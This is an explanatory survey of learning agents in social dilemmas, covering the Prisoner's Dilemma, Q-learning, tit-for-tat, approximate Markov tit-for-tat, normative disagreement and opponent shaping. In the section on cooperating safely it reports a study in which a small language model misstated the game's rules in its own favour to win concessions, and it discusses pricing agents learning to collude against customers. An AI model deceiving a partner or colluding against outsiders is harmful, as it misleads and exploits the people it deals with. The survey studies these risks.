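# Learning agents in social dilemmas with humans: criteria, evidence and the gap between laboratory and deployment

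## Social dilemmas, learning agents and mixed populations

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone acts selfishly. Examples include arms races, overused pastures and the slow progress of nations on climate change. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied these dilemmas among people and animals. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied them among learning agents, which are programs whose behaviour changes with experience. This work matters more in practice now that programs set prices, drive cars and negotiate for their owners. Such a program meets a mixed population of people, copies of itself and machines that others built differently. What would it take for it to learn to cooperate safely with all of them?

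### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (give up some of their own payoff to raise the joint payoff) or defect (raise their own payoff while lowering the other player's). In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play it for money with the following payoffs from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. The row player's points come first.

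| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 points by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 7 points in the first case and 17 in the second, so a player can prefer it without knowing what the partner will do. Game theorists call the 7-point difference greed and the 17-point difference fear. If both players reason this way, each gets 17 points instead of the 30 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

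That settles the game when it is played once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation in 1950, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The two did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, remarked that a game without a known last round has other equilibria. He described one in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, a strategy now called grim trigger.

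Its arithmetic is short. Let the game continue after each round with probability δ. In the experiment of Anwar and Georgalos δ is 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates expects

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ),

while a player who defects at once takes 37 and then gets 17 for as long as the game lasts:

37 + 17δ + 17δ² + … = 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ).

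Cooperation does at least as well when 30 ≥ 37(1 − δ) + 17δ, that is, when

δ ≥ (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35.

At 0.8, the comparison is 150 points against 105. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting permanently, neither can gain by being the only one to return to cooperation.

But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, so a player has to guess which equilibrium the partner will play. If the partner will play either grim trigger or permanent defection, then at δ = 0.8 grim trigger is the better choice when the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player exceeds about 27 per cent. At δ = 0.4, still above the threshold, the required chance is about 91 per cent. Cooperation is therefore possible in both games but a reasonable gamble only at δ = 0.8. People's behaviour in laboratory experiments is consistent with this. *On the Determinants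 of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of these experiments, found that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it, but that such an equilibrium does not by itself lead most people to cooperate.

### Groups, and dilemmas without labelled moves

Larger groups face the same problem in the public goods game. Each member decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four people have 10 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. If all contribute everything, the pot grows from 40 to 64 coins and each receives 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If one member holds back while the other three contribute everything, the pot grows from 30 to 48 coins and each member receives 12. The member who held back also keeps the original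 10, for a total of 22. Holding back pays more because each coin in the pot returns only 0.4 of a coin to the person who contributed it. The dilemma holds for any multiplier above 1 and below the number of members, but it weakens as the multiplier rises. At 3.6, for example, a contributor gets back 0.9 of each coin.

In both games the rules fix in advance which move counts as cooperation. A driver in heavy traffic has no single cooperative move, but gives way or pushes in through many small adjustments of speed and steering. Researchers usually model such situations as Markov games. At each step, every player observes all or part of the current state of the world and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and the policy's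 value is the expected sum of the rewards it brings, with later rewards discounted. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state and two actions.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than single actions. One of their test cases was a game called Gathering, in which two agents move about a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the grid for a while. Firing earns no points and is only useful for keeping the apples to oneself, so the rate of firing serves as a measure of defection. To check that Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues paired peaceable and aggressive policies in every combination and entered the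 average scores in a two-by-two table like the one above. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why independent learners drift into defection

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. The program acts, receives a number, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher numbers. In one common variety, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

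Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring.

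The formula has no term for a partner, so two programs that use it in the same game are independent learners, each treating the other as part of the environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the partner currently cooperates with probability q whatever the learner does, cooperating earns 30q points on average and defecting earns 37q + 17(1 − q). Defecting is therefore ahead by 17 − 10q points, which is never less than 7. Both learners move towards defection, so q falls and the lead grows towards 17. Defecting also damages future cooperation, but this happens later and indirectly, through changes in the partner's policy. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London, gives this as one reason why conventional learners end in mutual defection, since the immediate gain is much easier to learn about than the eventual loss.

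Experiments in the 1990s had already shown small neural networks settling on permanent defection in the repeated game. The 2017 work showed when this happens in a richer world. After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. Two of the findings are hard to reconcile with the theory of repeated games. Agents that discounted the future less defected more readily, although in the calculation above a longer future supports cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering the benefit of removing a rival comes late, so only a patient agent learns to do it. Larger networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game, in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. In both games the extra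 capacity went to the behaviour that was harder to learn, which was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack.

Those networks were tiny by present standards, but modern language models also seem to learn greedy play, despite starting from human text and training to behave well. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train open models from several families in three two-player dilemmas, with each agent trained on its own reward. Models from every family ended up playing greedily. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B, the models were more cooperative before this training than after it. In a bargaining game with messages, the agents learned to report their private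 information honestly but still claim all the coins.

Independent learners tend toward mutual defection, but no theorem rules out other outcomes. A learner that conditions its actions on the previous round can learn that defection brings retaliation. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied pairs of such learners that never stop exploring, and so never settle, and measured the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies. For some payoffs and learning parameters, they cooperate most of the time. This happens because a strategy survives random fluctuations when the estimated value of its preferred action is well above that of the alternative, and under some conditions this gap is wider for a forgiving form of reciprocity than for permanent defection. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports that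 even Q-learners without memory can cooperate in cycles, though only where the gain from joint cooperation is large.

### What people add

In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's announcement of the 2017 results, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) described trained agents as approximating *homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested agent of economic theory, a model that fits people less well.

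People also learn from experience in these games. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declines to low levels with experience where no equilibrium supports it. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) compared Q-learners with data from such experiments and concluded that Q-learners and people learn to cooperate under similar conditions, over the limited range of payoffs that the human data cover. But people have far less experience to learn from. A participant in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment made some 35 decisions, over seven games of about five rounds each, while an agent in Gathering had 40 million steps. An agent and a particular person have only a handful of rounds to learn about each other.

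People also care about fairness and will pay to enforce it. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that contributions in public goods games collapse into free-riding after several rounds but hold steady once participants can spend their own money to punish individual free-riders. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) found that learning agents cooperated more when given a dislike of unequal outcomes. But Baumann points out that one party may regard a split as fair while another regards it as exploitation, even when both know every payoff.

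In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human, a difference known as the machine penalty. An agent's record against other programs is therefore weak evidence of how people will treat it, even if it makes the same moves with them.

### Cooperating safely

Cooperative AI is the research programme that took up these problems under one name. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) defined it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that the field had spent too much effort on games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and too little on situations where interests partly agree and partly conflict. They also distinguished Cooperative AI from AI alignment, which concerns a "vertical" relation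 in which a machine should do what its human principal intends. Cooperative AI is mostly about "horizontal" relations among several principals whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. The programme sorts the skills required into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and contracts. Recent work such as *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites this agenda alongside its sequels, a 2021 comment in *Nature* and a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report on multi-agent risks.

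Joint welfare is a good aim, but it does not specify who gets what or who counts as a member of the group. An agent must meet four conditions to cooperate safely in a mixed population.

1. It is not easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is the obvious cure for greed. In the bargaining game these agents earned 49.9 points a round with each other, close to the maximum. Paired with greedy agents they earned 17.5, and the greedy agents 50.6.

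2. It does not exploit people. An agent that always defects is hard to exploit and takes whatever a trusting partner offers. Skill makes this worse. When Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed and much larger one, the small model sometimes misstated the rules of the game in its own favour, and the larger model gave way. A person with five rounds to work out what is going on may do no better.

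3. It does not cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues list criminals who trust one another and bidders who rig an auction. Pricing programs are the case closest to hand: if two sellers' programs learn to answer high prices with high prices, then what Meylahn and Schäfer measure as cooperation between learners is collusion against the customers.

4. It keeps these properties when its partners change. No policy can secure mutual cooperation with a partner that always defects, so any result about an agent is a result about the agent and its partners together. Good behaviour among copies of itself is weak evidence about strangers, and weaker still about people.

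The conditions are in tension. An agent that always cooperates exploits nobody but has no defence against exploitation, while one that always defects is protected but exploits partners who cooperate. The natural candidates are strategies between these extremes that cooperate as long as the partner does. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

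## Theory: what a cooperative agent should do, and an agent built to do it

### Tit-for-tat and the lists that followed it

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs for playing it. Each program played every other for 200 rounds, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 14 entries and came first. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

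Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It avoids needless conflict by cooperating as long as the partner does. It is provocable, meaning that it defects in response to an uncalled-for defection, and it then forgives. Its behaviour is also clear enough for the partner to recognise the pattern and adapt. Axelrod had expected that a player should be slow to anger, but found that a quick response works better, because a partner whose defections go unanswered may conclude that defecting is worthwhile. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, since it defects only after the partner has. It won by getting good joint results with many different partners.

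Some of this was an accident of the tournament's design. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the first tournament as a two-stage contest, in which the programs play in three groups and the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the contests, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. Together, the programs that are never the first to defect won 99.7 per cent. The tournament is therefore better evidence for that property, which Axelrod called being nice, than for tit-for-tat.

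Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran some 45,600 tournaments with entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies. No strategy did well in all conditions, and the winners of earlier tournaments were no longer among the best. Tit-for-tat has a known weakness when players sometimes make moves by mistake. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section and one defects by mistake, they begin retaliating in turn, each alternately receiving 37 and 0. Each then averages 18.5 points a round instead of 30, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore add generosity to Axelrod's list. They also found that a little envy and some cleverness help, which Axelrod had advised against, and that strategies do best when they cooperate about as often as the other entrants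 do on average. This last finding implies that how cooperative an agent should be depends on whom it will meet.

All these tournaments used one game with two labelled moves. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) wanted an algorithm that could build a lasting relationship with a person or a machine in any repeated two-player game. They also asked for generality, flexibility and learning speed. Generality meant performing well across many kinds of game. Flexibility meant needing no prior knowledge of the partner, deterring exploitation, and drawing cooperation out of a reluctant or distrustful partner. Learning speed meant doing this within a few rounds when the partner is a person. They compared 25 existing algorithms and found that a generalised tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but unreliably in other two-by-two games. The best performer, on which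 they built S#, learned to cooperate with like-minded partners and to exploit weaker ones. The three properties allow this exploitation. They describe an agent that serves its owner well, but cooperating safely requires more than that.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, stayed closer to Axelrod. Their agent should be simple to understand, nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it tries to avoid being exploited) and forgiving (it tries to return to mutual cooperation). They changed the setting to games like Gathering, where no single move counts as cooperation. The agent may practise the game for as long as its designers like, but it then meets an unknown partner for one game only, so it has to notice and respond to a defection before that game ends.

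### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

An agent in such a game cannot simply copy its partner's last move. If the partner has just taken something from the agent, the agent may have nothing within reach to take in return. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent instead keeps a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from cooperation. They called it approximate Markov tit-for-tat because it plays Markov games and uses neural networks to approximate the policies it needs. It works as follows.

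1. Before deployment, the designers train a cooperative policy by self-play, rewarding each copy with the sum of both players' rewards.
2. They train a defecting policy by self-play in the ordinary way, rewarding each copy with its own reward only.
3. In the actual game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each action a by the partner in state s, it computes a debit, D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*). Here a* is the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner, and Q is the total reward the partner can expect from taking the action now if both players cooperate afterwards.
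4. It adds each debit to a running total, W. While W stays below a threshold T, it goes on cooperating.
5. When W passes T, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k rounds. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is a number above 1.
6. It then sets W back to zero and returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

To estimate the debit, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state. Half start with the action the partner took and half with the cooperative action, and both players cooperate from then on. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves.

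In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the two trained policies would be "always cooperate" and "always defect". A partner who defects while the agent cooperates gets 37 points instead of 30, so the debit is 7. Each round of punishment gives the partner 17 points instead of 30, a loss of 13. With the threshold T at zero and α at 1.5, the partner has to lose more than 10.5 points, which takes one round. With α at 2, the partner has to lose more than 14, which takes two. If T were 10, the agent would not punish a single defection, which is useful when defections can be mistakes. A second defection would raise the debit to 14, and with α at 1.5 the agent would punish for two rounds.

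The partner gains at once and is punished later, so deterrence depends on δ, the chance that the game continues. At δ = 0.8, the partner expects to lose 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 points from one punished round, more than the 7 gained. For any δ above 7/13, or about 0.54, the agent can deter as effectively with one round of punishment as with grim trigger. Below that, the punishment must be longer, and below grim trigger's threshold of 0.35, no punishment is long enough.

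Short punishments work less well on a partner who is not deterred. If the partner always defects and k is 1, the agent alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and punishing, which earns it 17. It averages 8.5 points a round, half of what it would get by always defecting, while the partner averages 27. The partner would earn 30 a round if both cooperated, but this doesn't help the agent if the partner never finds out. With k at 4, the averages are 13.6 and 21. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to such a partner, because it then defects until the partner cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every punishment, which limits the losses to a stubborn defector but also means harsher treatment for a well-meaning partner who keeps making mistakes.

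### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved, under four assumptions, that a partner who knows everything about the agent can do no better than to cooperate when the agent cooperates and defect when the agent punishes. If the game begins with cooperation, cooperation continues.

- The agent has the exact policies and values, and there is no noise.
- Any cooperative policy for one player fits any cooperative policy for the other, and every such pair divides the total in the same way.
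- While the agent punishes, for however many rounds, the partner's best reply is to defect too and then return to cooperation.
- In every state, lasting mutual cooperation is worth more to the partner than lasting mutual defection, by a margin greater than d*/δ, where d* is the most that a single deviation can ever gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the last condition is 13 / (1 − δ) > 7/δ, which again simplifies to δ > 0.35. At δ = 0.8 the two sides are 65 and 8.75, so the condition holds easily.

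The proof uses the standard result that if a single departure from a policy never raises the payoff, whatever the state, then no other policy does better. The third assumption rules out such a gain during a punishment. During cooperation, a departure gains the partner at most d*, and the fourth assumption ensures that some finite punishment lowers the partner's payoff by more than that.

This result about incentives shows what a fully informed partner should do, but leaves open what a confused, stubborn or inexperienced one will do. Because the agent is simple to understand, people are supposed to respond to it as a fully informed partner would, but Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it only against other programs.

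### Coins and the three tests

The main test was a game called Coins. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The combined score is highest when each player takes only its own colour, but each has an incentive to take every coin. As the theory of independent learners would suggest, agents trained on their own reward picked up every coin they could reach, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards picked up only coins of their own colour.

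Lerer and Peysakhovich then paired four kinds of agent in every combination and averaged the scores over 1,000 games for each pair. The four were the two trained policies, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and a grim agent adapted from an older algorithm. The grim agent permanently defects once its partner takes an action that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have chosen for the partner. They defined three tests, in which S₁(X, Y) is the average score of a player using X against a partner using Y, S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average score, and C and D are the cooperative and defecting policies.

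- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X). This is how well the agent does with a copy of itself.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D). This is what the agent loses, compared with defecting, when its partner always defects. Zero is safe, and a large negative number means that the agent is easy to exploit.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D). This is how much better the partner does by always cooperating than by always defecting. A positive number means that cooperating with the agent pays.

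| Agent in Coins | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is the only one of these strategies that rewards its partner more for cooperating than for defecting. It does nearly as well with a copy of itself as a pure cooperator does with another pure cooperator. It loses something to a defector, but far less than a pure cooperator does. Results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which a player loses twice as much by conceding a point as it gains by scoring one. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

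None of the three tests detects an agent that exploits a trusting partner. An agent that always defects scores perfectly on Safety, and its poor IncentC score reflects its partner's incentives rather than the harm it does to that partner. The tournament scores do provide a way to check for exploitation. In Coins, a partner who always cooperated earned 68 points with another pure cooperator, 65 with approximate Markov tit-for-tat and −56 with a defector. So approximate Markov tit-for-tat also meets the condition of not exploiting others, at least with partners trained the same way.

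A learner might find subtler ways to cheat than a fixed defecting policy does, so Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy in Coins and trained a new, selfish learner against it. Paired with a pure cooperator, the learner came to exploit it. Paired with a defector, it also learned to grab coins, but slowly, because the defector left it few to practise on. Paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more. An agent that rewards and punishes consistently can thus teach its partner to cooperate without modelling how that partner learns. Later work on opponent shaping does try to model this. But the learner in Coins had a long training period to find out that cheating loses more reward than it gains, which a person will not have. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried to repeat the experiment in Pong but could not, because their training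 method was unstable with the settings it required.

### Judging by outcomes

The grim agent scores almost the same as an agent that always defects, even against a copy of itself. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, two grim players would cooperate forever. In Coins, there are often several equally good routes to a coin. If a partner goes up and then left when the grim agent predicted left and then up, the agent's rule counts this as defection. When two grim agents play each other, each soon sees a move it did not predict. Their score of 2, the same as for two defectors, suggests that this happened early in almost every game.

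Approximate Markov tit-for-tat compares what the actions are worth to the partner. If the partner takes a different route to the same coin and arrives at the same time, the partner gains nothing, so the debit is zero on average and cooperation continues. For the same reason, small errors in the agent's learned policy do little damage. This tolerance matters in a mixed population, where people and agents built by others will rarely cooperate in exactly the way the agent's own training suggests. Lerer and Peysakhovich credit the agent's success to judging actions by their value to the partner. The comparison with the grim agent does not quite isolate the effect of this choice, because the grim agent also never forgives. A forgiving agent that judged by actions would have recovered some of the lost points, but it would still have repeatedly punished innocent partners.

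### What the agent has to know

To judge by outcomes, the agent must know what each outcome is worth to its partner. The rules of Coins specify this, but outside the laboratory, finding it out may be the hardest part. Suppose the agent believes that the partner loses 13 points in a punished round, when the loss is only 3. It will punish a 7-point gain for one round, and the partner will still gain by defecting. If the agent overestimates what the partner gained, it will punish too much. It can also see a defection where there was none. Someone who takes the last parking space may have gained a little convenience or got to a hospital in time, and an agent that computes the debit from its own idea of the game cannot tell which. Asking the partner does not solve the problem, because the partner may gain by misreporting its preferences.

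The agent also needs a cooperative policy to compare the partner with, which assumes that it could practise the game beforehand. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents that have to learn the game while playing it, so a partner may act badly only because it has not yet learned to act well. They proposed judging the partner's learning instead of its actions. Their agent fits two models to the partner's recent moves, one that assumes the partner is learning to maximise joint welfare and one that does not, and punishes for a limited time if a statistical test rejects the first. In simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. With an ordinary selfish learner, the result was mutual defection, so the agent protected itself but, unlike the teacher in Coins, did not get its partner to cooperate.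 The method needs even more information than approximate Markov tit-for-tat does. The agents see each other's rewards, and the proof that neither side could gain by deploying a different learning algorithm assumes that each can verify whether the other is following a cooperative one.

### Agreeing on what counts as cooperation

Both agents treat cooperation as maximising some agreed measure, which in the experiments so far was the sum of the two players' rewards. That is hard to object to in a symmetric game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Coins, where maximising the sum also treats the players equally. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognised that people care about how gains are divided and about local norms. Their answer was that a designer can train the cooperative policy on a different objective, such as one that penalises inequality, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

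Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, made that swap and then paired agents that had different targets. Their simplest example is a game in which two players must choose the same concert, Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the largest product of the two scores, a third standard accepted in bargaining theory. All three principles are impartial, in the sense that swapping the players' names would not change which outcome ranks best under each. Two players who follow different principles can still end up at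 different concerts, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

Stastny and colleagues also built a version of Coins with the same difficulty. Two coins appear at a time, a joint coin that the players can collect only by stepping on it together and an individual coin that only the player of its colour can take. Collecting every joint coin maximises the total reward but favours one player. An inequality-averse target lets the disadvantaged player take an individual coin from time to time. Results were scored so that 0 means cooperation has failed and 1 is the best that either target allows. Pairs of approximate Markov tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both aimed for the largest total and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. When an agent trained on the total met one trained to avoid inequality, the score fell to 0.12, as the first can mistake its partner's collecting of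 individual coins for defection and punish it. With the roles reversed, the mixed pair scored 0.92, presumably because each agent's target then favoured the other player, so neither tried to take more than the other would allow.

Swapping the target is therefore an incomplete answer. It lets each designer choose a principle, but the trouble arises when designers choose different defensible ones. Learners trained by opponent shaping were given no principle, but they also failed in the concert game because separate training runs settled on different concerts. Clifton and Riché propose that the owners of the agents agree on a measure of welfare before deploying them. Two companies that expect to do business could do that, but a car's owner and a pedestrian cannot. Even an agreed measure may have several optimal solutions that the players still have to choose between.

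An agent can instead be given a set of acceptable principles, as in the flexible agents of Stastny and colleagues. When the partner appears to be following another principle in the set, a flexible agent picks a principle again at random rather than punishing. It punishes only behaviour that no principle in the set explains. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one, and making both flexible raised it to 0.91.

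However, an agent that accepts either principle can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The paper shows that no design can avoid this altogether, and the concert game illustrates why. Suppose the first player's policy is part of an equilibrium at Bach and the second player's is part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky. When they meet, the first player cannot average more than 2 points, its payoff at Stravinsky. If it could, it would also gain by using its Bach policy in the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player cannot average more than 1. Together they get at most 3, less than at either concert. An agent that does better than this with partners of both kinds must be giving way to some of them, and a partner who knows that can exploit it.

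The target also leaves out everyone except the two players. Between two rival sellers, approximate Markov tit-for-tat as published would punish a price cut as a defection. The designers could add the customers' losses to the target, but none of the criteria from Axelrod, Crandall, or Lerer and Peysakhovich requires this.

### Learning the conventions by watching

People mostly learn to cooperate by growing up among others who already get along and picking up their conventions, rather than by negotiating principles with strangers. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, asked how much an artificial agent would have to observe to do the same. In their model, two players with private preferences repeat a game for a fixed number of rounds. The agent first studies records of members of the population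 playing one another, which include the players' preferences. It then plays a member whose preferences it does not know, and its success is measured by how well that partner does.

Members of the population are consistent, meaning that against any partner, each earns almost as much as it would have by always playing the best single action against the same sequence of partner moves. They are also compatible, meaning that any two of them do about as well as they would in some equilibrium of the one-round game, chosen so that no other equilibrium is better for both players.

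Loftin and colleagues show that a learner needs members to be both consistent and compatible. If they are consistent but not compatible, the records may show only bad outcomes, and the agent cannot learn to do better from them, however many it has. If they are compatible but not consistent, one wrong move may bring permanent punishment, so the agent has to imitate them perfectly. For example, members might recognise one another by an opening sequence of five moves, with two possible actions each time. An outsider who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the sequence right, and the two players together can produce 1,024 different openings. The number of possible openings grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

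When both properties hold, the agent can stop imitating early. It copies the population's behaviour for the first few rounds, long enough for the two players to settle into a good pattern. Then it commits to a fixed way of playing, chosen so that the partner's best reply gives the partner about as much as the pattern did. A consistent partner will find a reply nearly that good. The data needed then grow exponentially with the length of the imitated opening rather than the length of the whole game. In a 20-round game with two actions, two types of preference and payoffs from 0 to 1, the published bound for keeping the error from imperfect imitation below 0.1 is about 36 million recorded games if the agent imitates five rounds, and more than 10¹⁸ if it imitates all twenty. These figures are upper bounds, and real conventions have regularities that a learner could use to learn from fewer games.

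*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025), by the same researchers, applies the result to AI assistants. Its hypothetical example is an assistant, trained on conversations between colleagues, that shares out work on a team. The assistant ignores some of what people tell it about their circumstances, so they stop telling it. Conversations between people contain few examples of colleagues who have given up in this way, so the assistant has not learned to ask. Small errors by an imitator change how people behave towards it, so imitating people is a poor training objective on its own. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment.

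The theorem also covers less of the present problem than the paper's title suggests. Loftin and colleagues point out that consistency is incompatible with cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a partner who cooperates every round, a conditional cooperator earns 30 points a round, while constant defection would have earned 37 against the same moves, so it fails the test by 7 points. A population with both properties would therefore defect, and the agent can learn from it only how to coordinate, as in the choice between concerts. Even there the standard is modest, because it compares the partner's payoff with what the partner would get in the acceptable equilibrium that is worst for them. The agent would fully meet this standard even if the second concert-goer got 1 point every time.

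## Simulations of learners that influence one another

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat taught a selfish learner to cooperate in Coins, but only because its designers had hand-coded how it rewarded and punished the learner. A learning agent might also discover for itself that it benefits from teaching. To do so, it has to choose actions partly for their effect on a learning partner's later behavior, which researchers call opponent shaping. In simulations, shaping has led selfish learners to cooperate, but it has also left one of them with nearly all the gains.

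### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, which goes by its initials, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards, each of which depends on both policies. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, treats θ₂ as fixed and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its reward fastest:

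θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁.

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁. A LOLA learner expects its partner to take a naive step too, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the partner's learning rate. It therefore tries to maximise its reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁, which leads to the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

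The extra term multiplies two quantities. The first, ∇₂V₁, measures how much a change in the partner's policy would help the agent. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how much a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. Their product pushes the agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, illustrates the sizes involved. Suppose the partner cooperates at random with probability q, while the agent copies the partner's last move with probability m and otherwise defects, and that q and m are both 0.5. Raising m makes the agent cooperate more often, which reduces its payoff by 6 points a round per unit of m, so a naive learner lowers m. But raising m also increases the partner's gain from each unit of q by 30 points per unit of m, and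 each unit of q raises the agent's payoff by 16.5 points. The extra term is therefore 30 × 16.5 × η, or 495η. If η is above about 0.012, this term outweighs the loss of 6 and the LOLA learner raises m. Once m passes about 0.57, the partner earns more by cooperating more, so q starts to rise as well.

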